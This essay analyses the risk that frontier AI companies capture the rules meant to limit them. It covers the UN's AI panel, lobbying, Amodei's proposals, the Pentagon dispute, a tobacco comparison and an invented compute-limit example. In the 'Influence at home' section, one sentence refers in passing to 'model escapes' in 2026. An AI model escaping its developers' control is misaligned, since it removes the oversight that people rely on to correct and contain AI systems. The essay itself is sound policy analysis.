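The companies also work together through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum funds safety research and publishes technical reports on subjects such as writing safety frameworks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The forum has no vote in any international body, but CORESTA, the tobacco research body, supplied ISO with methods without having one. If governments agreed on a limit and needed a test for it quickly, the forum might be the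 only organisation with one ready.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments a shared account of the evidence. On 12 February 2026 it appointed 40 members to serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The Associated Press reported that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

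Most of the members are academics. United Nations' *Panel Members* lists five who work for large companies:

| Member | Company | Country listed |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | France |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Ethiopia |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Germany |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce (also Stanford University) | Italy |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Russia |

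At least three others run or helped found smaller technology firms. Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Five of the panel's 40 members (12.5%) work for companies, far below the 38% of identified experts who did so on JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. The founding resolution also allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation. The country limit does little to restrict American companies, however, because the four with employees on the panel are represented by people of four other nationalities. Both members listed under the United States are university professors.

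Members of the UN's AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the public cannot see the disclosures. The founding resolution left open how the panel would set its working rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, at the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text.

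In July 2026 five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's first report for not showing that the panel is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that it names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of members' interests. They say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture. Other scientific bodies handle declarations in different ways:

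- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database.
- WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The climate panel keeps the forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and four colleagues recommend the first approach for the AI panel, together with a committee that can make members step aside. One of those colleagues, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

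Their criticism of the panel's evidence may matter more than the missing forms. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but its own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. Regulators of glyphosate had the same problem with manufacturers' studies. Replacing the five company employees with professors would not solve this problem, because the professors would have to use the same test results.

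Ukraine also raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary, and it does not show which way any bias would run, since someone who once gave money to an AI laboratory may now want strict limits on it.

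The panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments meet companies, academics and campaigners. The founding resolution scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot impose limits on it. Companies can speak there, but they have more to gain from persuading a government that will later negotiate such limits.

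### Influence at home

Interviews with 17 experts on AI policy give an early picture of how companies try to persuade the American government. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked them what capture of US policy would look like, which companies were trying to influence it, and how. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often named six mechanisms:

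| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and argue for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and access | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers learn about AI | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious firms | 7 |
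| Media capture | Shape press coverage | 7 |

The counts measure how many experts raised a mechanism, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Agenda-setting may have the highest count because it is easy to observe in public debate, whereas a withheld test result is hard for outsiders to notice. The interviews also took place before the model escapes and the White House accord of 2026.

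*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The study collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming regulators. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. A small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

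Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. But a company that can brief officials privately has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment. The study also measured what agencies received, but not whether any of it changed a rule.

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. Frontier AI companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides of the US debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 congressional elections. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20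 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The money bought advertising about candidates for Congress. Any effect on an international agreement is an inference, but a plausible one, because the Senate has to approve American treaties and Congress would pass the laws to carry them out.

The best-documented case of a government taking up an AI company's position comes from the EU. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French developer Mistral AI had lobbied against binding rules, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The final Act kept binding duties, so the effort largely failed. France had its own reason to protect one of Europe's few strong AI developers,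 and might have taken the same position without the lobbying.

The American government's position matches that of the companies less closely. The United States voted against a UN panel that includes employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also rejects global governance, while Anthropic asks for an agreement with China. The administration dislikes regulation and international bodies, so it would not need a company to persuade it to oppose limits.

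### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan to slow how fast companies make AI more capable. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

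The second step would need government help, because some of the coordination Amodei has in mind is "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Governments could permit such an agreement for the sake of safety, but they would have to make sure it did not also protect the companies from competition.

The sequel, published on 30 November, turns the plan into proposals for American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay proposes five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

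| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or third parties they license, and let the government block a model's training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the same access as employees to safety practices and risk controls |
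| Speed limit | Prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example by a waiting period before a new model can help to build the next |
| Pacing the frontier | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one way to limit AI would be to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The proposals would cover models that a company trains or uses only internally, whereas the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release.

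Amodei also wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). In a footnote, he welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An American negotiator who followed this advice would offer China cooperation on safety while trying to keep Chinese AI behind American AI.

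*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has taken the following steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

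Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These assessments are compatible, since a delay may set one company back considerably while its rivals continue. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

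### Whether the proposals serve Anthropic

Critics had accused Anthropic of seeking capture long before the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people seeking regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Amodei acknowledges these accusations in the September essay. Both critics also had interests at stake, since Sacks had invested in technology companies and Meta published open models.

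Tucker and colleagues follow Stigler, who expected industries to seek barriers against new competitors. Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators would cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could deter a smaller one. Chip controls and a ban on distillation would hold back Chinese rivals. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the lead of companies already at the front. Amodei also wants any power to block models to follow "a well-defined administrative process", which fits a grievance of Anthropic's own. Tucker and colleagues note that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used executive discretion to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

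Other parts of the essay are hard to explain this way. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow the federal rules from lawsuits. But Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proposed power to block models and the speed limit would also apply to Anthropic.

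The essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following an offering that raised $81 billion. That was too late to increase the price of the shares sold in the offering, but a reputation for caution may still help the company with customers, recruits and regulators. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

Making the proposals may also have required little sacrifice. A political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. Supporting a law that is unlikely to take effect is weaker evidence of a company's motives than delaying its own product, which requires some sacrifice whatever Congress does.

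In Crawford and Sobel's model, a company that wants lax rules is most believable when it says that its product needs strict ones. This makes Amodei's warnings more credible only if Anthropic would prefer lax rules. If strict rules would hurt its rivals more, Anthropic would be biased toward strict rules, and a regulator should discount the warnings. Anthropic's requests are documented, but the charge that it wants to shut out competitors and the claim that it is acting against its own interest are both inferences about its motives.

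Other critics think Anthropic is asking for too little. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of the proposed legislation but calls the company's safety standard "woefully inadequate". On this view, Anthropic encourages others to adopt its safety practices but also to race towards more powerful AI. A rule that copied Anthropic's practices could then fall short of the public aim even if the company proposed it in good faith.

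### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

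The dispute shows that a government can want fewer limits on AI than the company that builds it. A treaty could therefore end up weak because military agencies want few restrictions, even if companies have not captured the negotiations. The dispute does not show that Anthropic would accept limits set by others. The company wanted to set the restrictions itself, in its dealings with a customer. The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

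### Where capture of a future limit is most likely

AI companies disagree publicly about how strict regulation should be, so no single company is likely to prevail unopposed on the main question of whether to limit AI. Capture is more likely on details where the companies agree. All of them would save money if evaluators needed less time and access, and all have trade secrets to protect. None would gain much by arguing for stricter evaluations, just as no phone maker would gain much by arguing for a privacy safeguard that added a dollar to the cost of every phone.

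AI companies could weaken a treaty limiting AI by helping to write its definitions. Suppose a treaty required companies to wait 14 days before using any model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help build the next one. For a company that trains such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the cycle, but progress would slow by less than that because the company could continue its research with the previous model. It could also avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as significant. If the companies supplied the test of what is significant, they could decide how often the limit applied.

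Governments would also need to know what had happened inside a laboratory. The American hotline with China is for reporting incidents, but in most cases a government would learn of an incident from the company responsible. A company that chose and paid its own embedded evaluators could influence that information too.

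## Does the case for excluding tobacco companies apply to AI companies?

Governments negotiating a limit on AI will have to decide what part, if any, the companies may play in writing it. The tobacco guidelines suggest keeping the industry out. Applying that remedy to AI takes an argument with five premises:

1. The companies' interest conflicts with the aim of restraint.
2. Safeguards short of exclusion cannot manage the conflict.
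3. Rule-makers can get the knowledge they need elsewhere.
4. Company access leads to weaker rules.
5. Governments can enforce the exclusion, and it does not just move the companies' influence into governments.

The case for excluding companies from rulemaking depends on five premises: the companies have a conflict of interest, safeguards don't deal with it, their access does harm, people outside the companies also know what a sensible limit is, and the companies can't get the same result by lobbying governments in private. If either of the last two is false, exclusion could backfire. For cigarettes, all five are at least roughly true. The fifth is the weakest, because tobacco companies often work through finance and trade ministries.

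### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare how the tobacco and technology industries fund research in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They ask readers to imagine a large health policy conference where tobacco companies fund the event and many of the speakers. Policymakers who followed Article 5.3 would not take advice from those speakers, yet many machine-learning researchers see nothing wrong with a similar arrangement in their own field. Every year from 2015, the top sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, included at least two large technology companies.

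By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council had spent over $130 million on research that produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to projects that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The companies then showed juries a list of the universities they had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the careers of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see how far technology companies' money reaches.

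| | All computer scientists | Those with a paper on AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 267 | 49 |
| Received a company grant or award (yes / no / unknown) | 77 / 72 / 118 | 19 / 14 / 16 |
| Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding (yes / no / unknown) | 125 / 23 / 119 | 32 / 1 / 16 |

Among the ethics researchers whose history was known, 32 of 33 (97%) had a tie to a large technology company. This figure is probably too high, because one internship is enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a complete CV. But even if none of the other 16 had a tie, the share would be 65%. The data end in April 2020, before Anthropic existed, and cover only elite universities.

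These ties do not show that anyone's conclusions changed. Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse the companies of deliberate manipulation, because no court case has released files like the tobacco industry's. They also concede that the analogy is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Tobacco researchers can buy the product they study, but critical research on AI is nearly impossible without access to systems, such as unreleased models, that the companies protect as trade secrets.

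They want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies, but they would let companies fund technical research. By the same logic, a treaty could bar companies from deciding how much risk is acceptable but still let officials ask them how a model works.

### Whether the companies' interest conflicts with restraint

Frontier AI companies compete by making their models more capable, so a limit on capability would cost them sales. Their own safety policies tend not to interfere with their business. When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", as Yew and Judge (2025) note in *Anti-Regulatory AI*.

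AI companies' interests conflict less with the public's than tobacco companies' do. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas an AI company could earn a great deal from models that stay within regulatory limits. It would also suffer if its own model caused a disaster, so its interests partly coincide with the public's.

An AI company's interest in avoiding harm coincides only partly with the public's, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so the release looks profitable. This conflict would remain even if the company understood the risk perfectly and told the truth about it, though "irreconcilable" is too strong a word for it.

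### Strict rules that hamper rivals

Some critics have the opposite worry, that leading AI companies want strict rules because the rules would hurt their rivals more. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which Metcalf means powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". In the theory's standard example, Baptists supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers.

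A limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) could favour a leading company. If the company had just trained a model at the limit, no rival could train a larger one. A company with more efficient methods would get more out of the same compute. Fixed costs would also fall hardest on small developers. A $20 million annual inspection would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $40 million.

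In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that this motive is common, writing that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. During the Bletchley Park summit, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that smaller challengers were also asking for government intervention. Both observations predate Amodei's proposals, which would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals.

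A government can reduce the advantage to large companies without weakening the rule. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests requirements that grow with a model's capability, free compliance software, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. Governments would have to keep adjusting any threshold, because smaller companies will soon reach a level that only the largest reach today.

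A company that wants strict rules for private reasons still has a conflict of interest, because it would choose the limit that best protected its lead. But a regulator can no longer assume that every company is asking for too lax a rule. That is a reason to question several companies, since in Krishna and Morgan's model, experts with opposite biases are more useful together. A rule could also protect a leading company and still make AI safer, and governments would then have to decide whether the added safety justified the loss of competition.

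### Whether safeguards can manage the conflict

Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough, because it only tells people that a problem exists. Following the ethicist Daniel Goldberg, they prefer *sequestration*, which means ending or sharply reducing the relationship between an industry and the people meant to judge it. Ball explains why milder safeguards may fail. Officials who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them, and this deference can develop through ordinary contact, without corruption.

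Ball proposes competing private overseers instead of a single government regulator. AI developers could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government had authorised. If the body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, the law would protect the developer from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The proposal includes safeguards to stop these bodies from competing by lowering their standards.

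Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would make oversight compulsory. They want to solve two problems at once. Governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, but if they leave the task to industry, companies end up making value judgements that belong to the public. The plan has three parts:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents.
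2. It licenses private regulators and audits whether they achieve that outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator.

Under the plan, governments would still choose the goals, which matters most for a limit on AI. Clark works for Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry it would regulate.

A private regulator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Yew and Judge compare company-funded AI evaluation to credit rating, where agencies earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this leniency. Audits could work for common failures such as fraudulent bank transactions, but they would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients together had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another's had a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, there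 would be about a 90% chance that neither group caused one, and the government would then see no difference between the regulators even though one was ten times worse.

Ball's plan is also weak as a restraint because a company that wanted to exceed the limit could decline to join. Private inspectors might still help check compliance with a treaty, provided governments assigned them and paid them from a common fee.

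WHO's rules on outside organisations and the Montreal Protocol's panels suggest a different safeguard, letting companies supply facts but keeping them out of the decision. Facts can be tested and a company that lies about them can be caught, but no test can show whether a 1% risk is worth taking. The case for excluding companies is therefore much stronger for setting the limit on risk than for gathering the evidence.

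### Whether rule-makers can get the knowledge elsewhere

Governments can learn some of what they need without asking AI companies. Ball notes that computing hardware is easier for policymakers to track than software because it is a physical good. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold, and electricity suppliers know how much power a data centre uses.

Outsiders have a much harder time learning what a new AI model can do. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only five to ten American companies build frontier AI, and regulation's main task, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the technology's risks. Until a company releases a model, the company holds nearly all the evidence about it.

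Groups outside industry supply more of the published evidence. Tran and colleagues studied comments to US federal agencies and found that universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length, and that universities cited research articles about eight times as often. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

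The study suggests that a committee could assemble the published science without the companies, but it would still lack their unpublished test results, which a regulator also needs. The study did not measure what companies know but leave out of their comments, and its "business" category covers firms of every kind.

A government can compel companies to share what they know without letting them help write the rule. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that any company releasing a frontier model also release a much smaller version trained on the same data. Outside researchers could study the small version and apply what they learned to the large one. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in large models, so this would not replace tests of the frontier model.

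The EU already requires reports of serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that such duties protect regulators against "unknown unknowns", the dangers they would not think to ask about. It adds that the duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident, so a company that influenced the definition could keep much of what it knows private.

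Governments should not wait until they understand the risks of AI before requiring companies to disclose their tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. A disclosure rule needs less justification than a limit on companies' models, and it would help governments decide whether a limit was necessary.

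AI rule-makers can get some of the knowledge they need elsewhere, but they must get the rest from the companies. The tobacco guidelines treat facts that only the industry holds in a similar way, by requiring companies to report their marketing and lobbying. Refusing all evidence from AI companies would go further than those guidelines do.

### Whether access leads to weaker rules

AI companies have had plenty of access to rule-makers, and critics have documented how they used it. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 27 patterns of capture in earlier literature and media reports. It then found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 articles published around the AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The count measures how often articles described conduct that fitted a pattern, not how often the conduct changed a rule.

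Yew and Judge describe a subtler kind of influence. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look adequate. But the companies also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 response to the US government. In 2024 Anthropic gave the early state of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when commenting on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Research funded by companies and governments then makes both the tests and the voluntary system more credible.

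Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. The companies may have been right that the science was young, and a law that prescribed the tests of 2024 in detail would have become outdated. Their advice was weaker as an argument against having any binding rules, because companies can be required to report test results even if the tests are imperfect.

The effect of a company's access to rulemakers depends, in each case, on what would have happened without it. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. But academics and small developers who share their code also had reasons to want the exemption. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes Microsoft's part in debates on a facial recognition law in Washington State. The company had proposed independent testing and human review, and one of its aims was to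 avoid a ban. Those rules would have been stricter than no law but weaker than a ban, so whether Microsoft weakened the outcome depends on whether legislators would otherwise have passed a ban.

Research on American rulemaking partly supports the premise. According to a review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through public comments, but later studies with better data found that they did. However, a study by Love of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. The evidence from the EU's code of practice is also mixed, since the text on copyright moved towards the companies' position while the duty to report incidents became more demanding.

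Weakening an AI safety rule slightly could do great harm if it changed who bears the duty. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a company that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules aimed mainly at the second company can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all. A frontier company has an interest in moving duties onto its customers. If it succeeded and the paper's prediction held, the result would be strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because the public would be better off without the rule. The finding is theoretical, and few AI rules are old enough to test it.

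Giving companies access to rulemaking therefore risks weakening the rules, particularly when they help with the drafting or meet officials in private. The evidence does not show that access usually weakens rules.

### Whether exclusion would work

A ban would be easier to enforce against frontier AI companies than against the tobacco industry, because there are few of them and a tobacco ban has to cover growers, retailers and distributors. A committee could list the AI companies by name and refuse to admit their employees.

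The boundary becomes harder to draw after that. Google builds frontier models but also designs chips and rents out computing power. Nvidia sells the chips that a compute limit would restrict, so it has a stake in the limit too. A ban on every expert who had ever taken money from a large technology company would have excluded 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose histories Abdalla and Abdalla could establish. A workable rule would probably cover current employees and people with recent funding, which would still leave some conflicts of interest.

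Excluded companies could also work through their governments, as tobacco companies have done. AI companies may not need to persuade their governments much. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both companies and governments claim that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, a claim the paper calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". A delegation that believes this would argue for a loose limit even if no company had ever contacted it, so excluding companies would not change its position.

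Excluding the companies would also give governments more control, which they could abuse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. It cites the United States, where a new administration revoked the previous one's order on AI safety and changed the role of the federal institute that tests models. Companies kept out of the drafting would still need a way to appeal against such abuses, for example to a court or an independent tribunal.

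Ball adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might lobby too, because they all stand to lose business to AI and may want rules that protect their jobs. This is a serious concern for a general AI regulator, but less so for a committee that sets a limit on training, because such a limit does not decide who may use AI in a courtroom or a clinic.

Despite these problems, keeping companies off the committee would make it harder for them to influence its decisions, though not impossible. A company that has to persuade a finance ministry competes with other ministries for the government's attention, and other countries can reject the government's eventual position. A treaty could also make any remaining influence more visible by requiring delegations to disclose their meetings with companies.

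### Four rules of participation

Exclusion is one of several ways to limit what companies do. The table compares four rules, from the most open to the strictest.

| Rule | What companies may do | What must be true for it to be the right rule | Main cost | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Join the drafting after declaring their interests | There is a conflict of interest, but others can allow for it | Companies can still shape the wording | The Montreal Protocol's expert panels |
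| Comment without drafting | Comment on public drafts on the same terms as everyone else | There is a conflict, and company drafting weakens rules | Drafters cannot check claims based on private data | The EU code of practice |
| Answers on request | Answer questions, with penalties for false or incomplete answers | There is a conflict, access weakens rules, and officials know enough to ask and check | Expert staff, laboratories and protection for trade secrets | WHO's rules on outside organisations; the reporting duties in the tobacco guidelines |
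| Exclusion | Nothing, including supplying evidence for the rule | All five premises | Decisions made without the companies' unpublished data | The ban on delegating tobacco tracking to the industry |

None of the earlier cases is an exact match. The Montreal panels wrote technical advice, not the treaty, and they worked best when rival companies had an incentive to correct each other. Independent experts drafted the EU code, but model providers also got private workshops, so they did not comment on the same terms as everyone else. The tobacco tracking clause was practical because governments could buy a tracking system from another supplier, but no other supplier has a frontier company's test results.

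A duty to answer accurately would have to cover unfavourable and abandoned tests too. Requests only work if officials know which questions to ask, so officials should combine them with a standing duty on companies to report incidents and the results of required tests.

Companies may resist because they fear that an aggressive regulator would use the information against them. Ball suggests a neutral private intermediary and says the Frontier Model Forum already plays this role. But the forum's members are the companies themselves, so it is hardly neutral enough to advise on a limit that would bind them. A better safeguard would be a rule that governments may use the information only to set and enforce the limit.

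### An illustration: a limit on training compute

The following example uses invented companies and figures. A committee of governments must set a limit on the compute used to train any one model. The committee measures compute in units of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, would take about 58 days to perform one unit.

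The governments have agreed that a model is too dangerous if it succeeds at more than 20% of the tasks in a test of help with making pathogens. They will therefore set the limit at the largest whole number of units that keeps models below 20%. Models available to the public have used at most one unit. A company called Alpha has privately trained larger ones and has these results:

| Training compute (units) | Tasks completed with one attempt | Tasks completed within four attempts |
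|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 3 | 5% | 19% |
| 4 | 15% | 48% |

The last column assumes that every task is equally hard and that the attempts are independent. At three units, for example, the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Four attempts is the better test because someone misusing a model could try more than once, so the right limit is three units. But Alpha could truthfully report the one-attempt results and argue that four units are safe, much as cigarette makers could cite low readings from the ISO smoking machine.

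A smaller company, Beta, cannot afford to train a model on more than two units. A limit of two units would not restrict Beta, but it would stop Alpha from pulling further ahead.

If the rules require only disclosure, engineers from both companies declare their employers and join the drafting group. Alpha's engineers propose the one-attempt test. Beta's engineers have a reason to expose the test's weakness, and the group settles on four attempts and a limit of three units. Because both companies benefit, they then agree on a definition of training that counts only the first stage and leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ball describes a similar gap in real thresholds, which missed the first reasoning models because the thresholds predated that kind of training. Only rival companies have checked Alpha's data, and the draft lets each company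 report its own compute through an auditor it hires.

If companies may comment but not draft, independent experts write the text. They start with a cautious limit of two units, based on the public models. Alpha submits its one-attempt results, which nobody outside the company has checked, and asks for four units, while Beta supports two. The experts distrust both and compromise on three. This is the right number, but only by luck, since they would have chosen it even if three units had produced a 40% success rate. The experts can have public inspectors verify compliance, but they rely on the companies' comments to judge how much access the inspectors will need.

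When companies answer on request, the committee orders both of them to hand over all their results, including those from abandoned tests. Staff from a public laboratory then run the test on Alpha's models. They allow four attempts, find success rates of 19% at three units and 48% at four, and report both. The governments set the limit at three units. Alpha supplies the crucial evidence without choosing the test, the wording or the number.

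Public inspectors later check compliance by comparing the companies' training logs with chip sales and electricity use. A cluster of 50,000 chips would need about 174 days to perform three units, so if the cluster has run for only 100 days, inspectors can rule out a breach without relying on the logs. If it has run for a year, they need accurate logs to tell one oversized model from several permitted ones, so penalties for false records matter most in that case.

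Under exclusion, the committee knows only that public models with one unit of compute complete 2% of the tasks within four attempts. It cannot tell how quickly the danger grows with more compute. If cautious, it might stop at one unit and give up the benefits of models that would have been safe, or if bolder, it might choose four and allow a model that succeeds almost half the time. The committee has no company data to check when it writes the limit, but inspectors would have to demand company logs to enforce it. They can estimate each company's total compute from chip and electricity records, but they cannot see how the company divided it among models. Exclusion could therefore cover writing the limit but not enforcing it.

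The committee would also have to revisit the limit regularly, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Ball put the improvement at around 400% a year in 2025. At that rate, a company limited to three units could achieve as much after one year as it could with 15 units today. To hold capability constant, the committee would have to cut the limit to 0.6 units. Only the companies would know how much their methods had improved, and each would have a reason to understate it.

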